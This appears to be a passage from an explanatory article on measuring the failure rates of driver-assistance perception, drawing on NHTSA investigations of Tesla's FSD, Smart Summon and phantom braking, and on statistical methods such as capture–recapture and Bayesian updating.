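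Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because with only nine crashes the 95% confidence interval for the share affected runs from 7% to 70%, and the update might not have prevented the crashes it affected. NHTSA's 2026 notice of the same title, which opened the second stage, extends the concern to the updated software and raises the number of vehicles to an estimated 3,203,754. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

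Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD in use. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

The second stage includes six more recent incidents. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, how often the degradation detection is right and wrong, and for the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the crash data. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation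 as under way.

### What a failure rate would require

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate. The number of vehicles does not even show how many people use the system. Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD customers worldwide for the third quarter of 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), and some of them drive far more than others. The crash rate in poor visibility is

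$$\lambda=\frac{N}{c\,D\,s}$$

where N is the number of crashes found, c is the fraction of all such crashes that investigators find, D is the distance driven with FSD on, and s is the share of that distance in poor visibility. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that D is 5 billion km.

| Share of distance in poor visibility | Share of crashes found | Crashes per 10 million km in poor visibility |
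|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 50% | 3.6 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 7.2 |

The same nine crashes give rates that differ by a factor of 16. Chance adds further uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for an observed count of nine runs from about 4 to 17.

In its letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply D, but not for mileage by visibility, which is needed for s. The cars' own logs are a poor source for s, because if the degradation detection misses half of the foggy kilometres, the calculated crash rate will be double the true rate. Using weather records and the sun's position avoids this problem, but neither shows dust.

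The crash count and the distance also have to use the same definitions. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility leaves out conditions that the car can clear, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on, so the distance has to leave out driving in those conditions too. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA counted a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began. The 2026 letter uses 15 seconds. A crash that began 20 seconds after the driver took control from FSD would count under the first rule but not the second.

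If two sources record crashes independently, engineers can estimate how many both have missed. Suppose 60 crashes appear in the cars' data and 40 in police reports, with 20 in both. The cars' data contain half of the crashes known to the police, so they probably contain half of all crashes, which makes the total 120. Together the sources list 80, so another 40 are missing from both. This method, called capture–recapture, usually gives too low a total for crashes, because severe crashes are likely to appear in both sources and minor ones in neither.

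Finding crashes in company records can also take a lot of manual work. In a separate investigation of traffic violations by FSD, Tesla told NHTSA that keyword searches returned many unrelated records. Asianet Newsable reported that Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day.

Outside engineers can check little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors would benefit from them. According to an August 2025 memo, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, no public version of a later answer exists. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly US crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on, but the federal records are redacted.

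A third investigation had a better denominator because Tesla can count the sessions. It concerned Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a Tesla across a car park by phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) reports 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, in "millions" of sessions. If "millions" means at least two million, the rate is at most about 8 reported incidents per 100,000 sessions.

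Even this count does not give the crash rate under a particular condition. In two of the crashes, snow covered the front cameras and the software did not detect it. If one session in 10,000 started with snow on the cameras, two million sessions would include only 200 such cases, and two crashes among them would be a crash rate of 1%.

### The investigation of unexpected braking

False alarms appear in different records, such as complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of Teslas braking for no visible reason, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 vehicles. The investigation later grew to cover 695,000 vehicles from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 and announced this on 2 July, as Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected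 braking* (2026).

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 reports, after removing duplicates, and no crashes. Typically, a car at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA closed the case, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but added that closing it did not establish that no defect exists.

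The investigations include about 25,900 reports of false alarms and nine crashes linked to poor visibility. The ratio of these counts is not a reliable estimate of how often false alarms occur relative to misses, because a driver feels every hard braking that a false alarm causes but notices a miss only if it has consequences.

Complaints are also an unreliable count of false alarms. They rose when a recall, the opening of the investigation and press articles drew attention to the problem. Tesla released two software updates to address it in early 2022, and complaints eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Better software probably explains much of that decline, but drivers may also have got used to the braking or stopped expecting a complaint to help.

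A higher detection threshold can also reduce complaints while causing more misses, which go unreported. NHTSA asked Tesla about this possibility in its July 2026 letter. For every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, Tesla must report the counts of correct and wrong detections and describe any trade-offs it observed.

### Disagreement between sensors

Engineers can use one sensor to look for another's misses. For example, they can match the objects that a camera and a radar report at the same moment, and list those that only the radar found. A person then reviews the recordings to remove the radar's false alarms. The camera's estimated miss rate is the number of objects left on the list divided by the number of real objects that the radar detected.

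Reviewing the disagreements is essential when misses are rare. If the camera misses 6.6 people in 10,000 and one radar report in 1,000 is false, counting every disagreement as a miss gives a miss rate of about 17 in 10,000.

Objects that both sensors miss never appear on the list. If both have the same miss rate p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{p-P(\text{both miss})}{1-p}=(1-\rho)\,p$$

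The estimate is correct if the sensors are independent. If the checker is a second network that processes the same camera images, most misses may go undetected. At the correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between image classifiers, the method would find only 26% to 43% of the errors. Fog affects all cameras, so a car that has only cameras has no independent check in fog. Its developers can fit lidar or radar to some test cars, but those cars then have to drive through enough fog for some misses to occur.

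### Later images that reveal an earlier miss

A car usually gets closer to whatever is ahead of it, so the detector may find an object in a later image that it missed earlier. Suppose the detector first reports a parked lorry at 30 m. Software uses the car's recorded movement to calculate where the lorry was in the previous images. If the lorry was in view and nothing hid it, the detector missed it in every earlier image without a matching box.

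The calculation is most reliable for stationary objects. A pedestrian may have just stepped out from behind a van, and the software would then count misses that never happened. Engineers can reduce this error by checking a sample of the images by hand.

The more serious bias is that the method finds misses only for objects that are detected at least once. In the earlier example with ten images per person, a miss rate of 10% per image and a correlation of 0.5 between images, the tracker failed to confirm 720 people in 10,000. The network missed about 130 of those 720 in all ten images, so no later detection would reveal them. The estimated miss rate per image would be 8.8%, close to the true 10%, but the method leaves out nearly a fifth of the failed encounters, including the most dangerous ones. If errors always lasted for the whole encounter, the method would find no misses.

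### Human takeovers

When a driver takes over, the car can save the sensor data from the preceding seconds. Reviewers then work out why the driver intervened, and a simulation can estimate what would have happened if the driver hadn't. Takeovers can reveal an object that none of the car's sensors detected.

Counts of driver takeovers are an imperfect measure of perception failures, because drivers also take over when they want a different lane or feel uncomfortable, and they don't catch every failure. If a software update halves the number of dangerous misses, but drivers come to trust the system more and pay less attention, the number of takeovers prompted by those misses could fall by more than half.

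| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misses | 100 | 50 |
| Share that drivers catch | 90% | 50% |
| Takeovers because of a miss | 90 | 25 |
| Dangerous misses that nobody catches | 10 | 25 |

The takeover rate falls by a factor of 3.6, even though drivers fail to catch two and a half times as many misses. A high takeover rate can therefore result from poor software or from attentive drivers.

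Evidence from Tesla's cars suggests that this concern is realistic. NHTSA said in its July 2026 letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD or that they had to intervene. In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, NHTSA concluded that the system's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient given its need for constant supervision. A driver who is asleep will not take over at all. Digital Trends reported that after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, though they had not confirmed that FSD was active.

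Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026. In the release notes, which Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate". *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, points out that Tesla did not disclose how it calculated this figure.

A fleet of this size could test the claim quickly. If the old version needed one critical intervention per 1,000 km, 75,000 km without one would support a 25-fold improvement at 95% confidence. The hard part is deciding which interventions are critical and whether drivers are as attentive as before. According to the same release notes, version 15 makes driver monitoring less strict in the profiles for higher speeds.

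### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy from the network's own signals. The simplest averages the probabilities the network assigns to its outputs being correct. If a classifier gives 1,000 outputs with an average probability of 97%, about 30 should be wrong, provided the probabilities are still accurate in the new conditions.

Errors in these probabilities are large compared with safety targets. In Gerber and colleagues' simulated traffic, the decision tree's estimates differed from the observed error frequencies by about 2.6 percentage points (root mean square), almost always on the cautious side. The random forest's estimates were off by about 34 points. Unfamiliar conditions would probably make the estimates worse. Averaging the probabilities also leaves out pedestrians the system misses completely, because they are never assigned one.

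Liu, Khan and colleagues, in *Performance and Failure Cause Estimation for Machine Learning Systems in the Wild*, train a second, larger network to predict whether each output of the network in service was correct and, if not, whether poor localisation, an obstruction, blur or lighting caused the error. The device stores the first network's internal signals and outputs, and the second network uses them when the device is idle. The images never have to leave the device.

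One of the test systems decides whether a person is facing the camera. It was right on 98.8% of unaltered images but only 80.7% of a set in which four fifths of the images had two artificial defects. The second network was also trained on these defects, so it may not recognise failures with other causes. The test images came from only two people, so the effective sample is far smaller than 17,226 images.

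Even a good judge is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose it flags a fraction t of wrong outputs and a fraction u of correct ones. If it flags a fraction f of all outputs, the true error rate is

$$e=\frac{f-u}{t-u}$$

Suppose a judge flags 90% of wrong outputs (t = 90%) and 5% of correct ones (u = 5%). On Liu and colleagues' altered images, where the error rate is 19.3%, it would flag 21.4% of outputs, which is close to the true rate. On the unaltered images, where the error rate is 1.2%, it would flag 6%, five times the true rate. For a system that is wrong once in 10,000 outputs, it would flag about 5%, or 500 times the true rate.

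The formula corrects this only if engineers know u very precisely. Getting u wrong by a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate by about 12 errors in 10,000, far more than the one in 10,000 they are trying to measure. Measuring u that precisely in service would take a large set of labelled field images. Judges of this kind are more useful for choosing which recordings people should review.

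### Updating an estimate with field counts

Engineers can combine an estimate made before release with failures counted in service. A convenient method is to express the earlier evidence as a failures in b million kilometres. If they then find N failures in D million kilometres of service, the updated rate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{a+N}{b+cD}$$

where c is again the fraction of failures that they find. In statistical terms, the prior is a gamma distribution and the field count follows a Poisson distribution.

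Suppose engineers estimate from tests that a perception system fails twice per million km, with as much uncertainty as if they had seen 4 failures in 2 million km. The 95% interval for the rate is then 0.5 to 4.4. In the first 3 million km of service, they find 12 failures. If they find every failure, the combined estimate is (4 + 12)/(2 + 3) = 3.2 per million km, with an interval of 1.8 to 4.9. If they find only half, the 3 million km count as 1.5 million, and the estimate is 16/3.5 ≈ 4.6.

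The field count of 12 failures is twice the six expected. If the true rate were exactly two, 12 or more failures would occur only 2% of the time, and the engineers would reject their estimate. But the estimate was uncertain, and accounting for that raises the chance to 9%. The field data therefore cast some doubt on the estimate but don't clearly contradict it.

If field results contradict the earlier estimate, averaging the two is a mistake. The tests may have used unrealistic fog or the wrong exposure shares for each condition, and engineers need to find out which. Counting failures separately for each condition class helps, because errors can cancel out in the total. A detector that does better than predicted on clear days and worse in fog may match the predicted overall failure rate, but fail more often than predicted if it moves to a foggier region.

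A confident gamma prior can outweigh the field data for a long time, a risk that conservative Bayesian inference limits.

### Software updates and changing conditions

After an update, engineers can keep part of the old evidence instead of restarting the count at zero. They multiply both the old failures and the old distance by a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the car in the last example, with all its failures found, receives an update and then drives 1 million km without a failure.

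| Weight of the old evidence | Old failures and distance after weighting | Estimated failures per million km | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 in 5 million km | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 3.2 in 1 million km | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 0% | None | None observed | 3.0 |

The bound is lowest when the engineers discard the old evidence, because the old record is poor. If the record were good, discarding it would raise the bound. Engineers therefore have to choose how much weight to give the old evidence before they see the new results, or they could pick the weight that makes the system look safest. Giving the old record any weight also assumes that it is still relevant.

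Smart Summon received six relevant updates between January and November 2025, several of them to detect blocked cameras, so an incident rate for the whole period mixes different systems. Splitting the counts by software version requires knowing which version each car had at the time. NHTSA lacked this information for the update to Tesla's degradation detection.

As Digital Trends points out, a high recall completion rate shows only that cars received the fix, not that it works. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to improve how Autopilot keeps drivers engaged, using a software update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry four months later, after crashes in cars that already had the update.

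Conditions also change while the software stays the same. The number of active FSD customers rose by two thirds in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and new customers may drive in different weather or on different roads. If engineers have a separate rate for each class of conditions, they can re-weight those rates to match the new mix of conditions, but they cannot adjust a single total, such as the nine crashes, without knowing the distance driven in each class.

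### Comparing predicted and observed rates

A fair comparison requires engineers to record the predicted rate, its unit and the scoring rule before they look at the field data. They then count failures of the same software version over a known distance or number of hours. If the prediction implies ten failures and they find 16 or more, they can reject the prediction as too low at the 5% level. This test has an 84% chance of detecting a true rate twice as high as predicted. The exposure needed to expect ten failures is 5 million km at a predicted rate of two per million kilometres, and 100 million hours at one per 10 million hours.

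In street drives, Lambertenghi and colleagues compared errors on recordings with failures in a moving car, but they did not test a predicted failure rate against a service record. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for data closer to such a test, namely the crash-rate reduction expected from each relevant update and the reduction that followed. These answers were due by 23 September 2026.

Such a comparison would still measure crashes rather than misses, and would depend on finding the same share of crashes before and after each update. If Tesla's labelling improved in the meantime, a safer version could appear to crash more often. Incomplete counts can also hide a bad prediction. If engineers find only half of the failures, a system that fails twice as often as predicted will appear to match the prediction.
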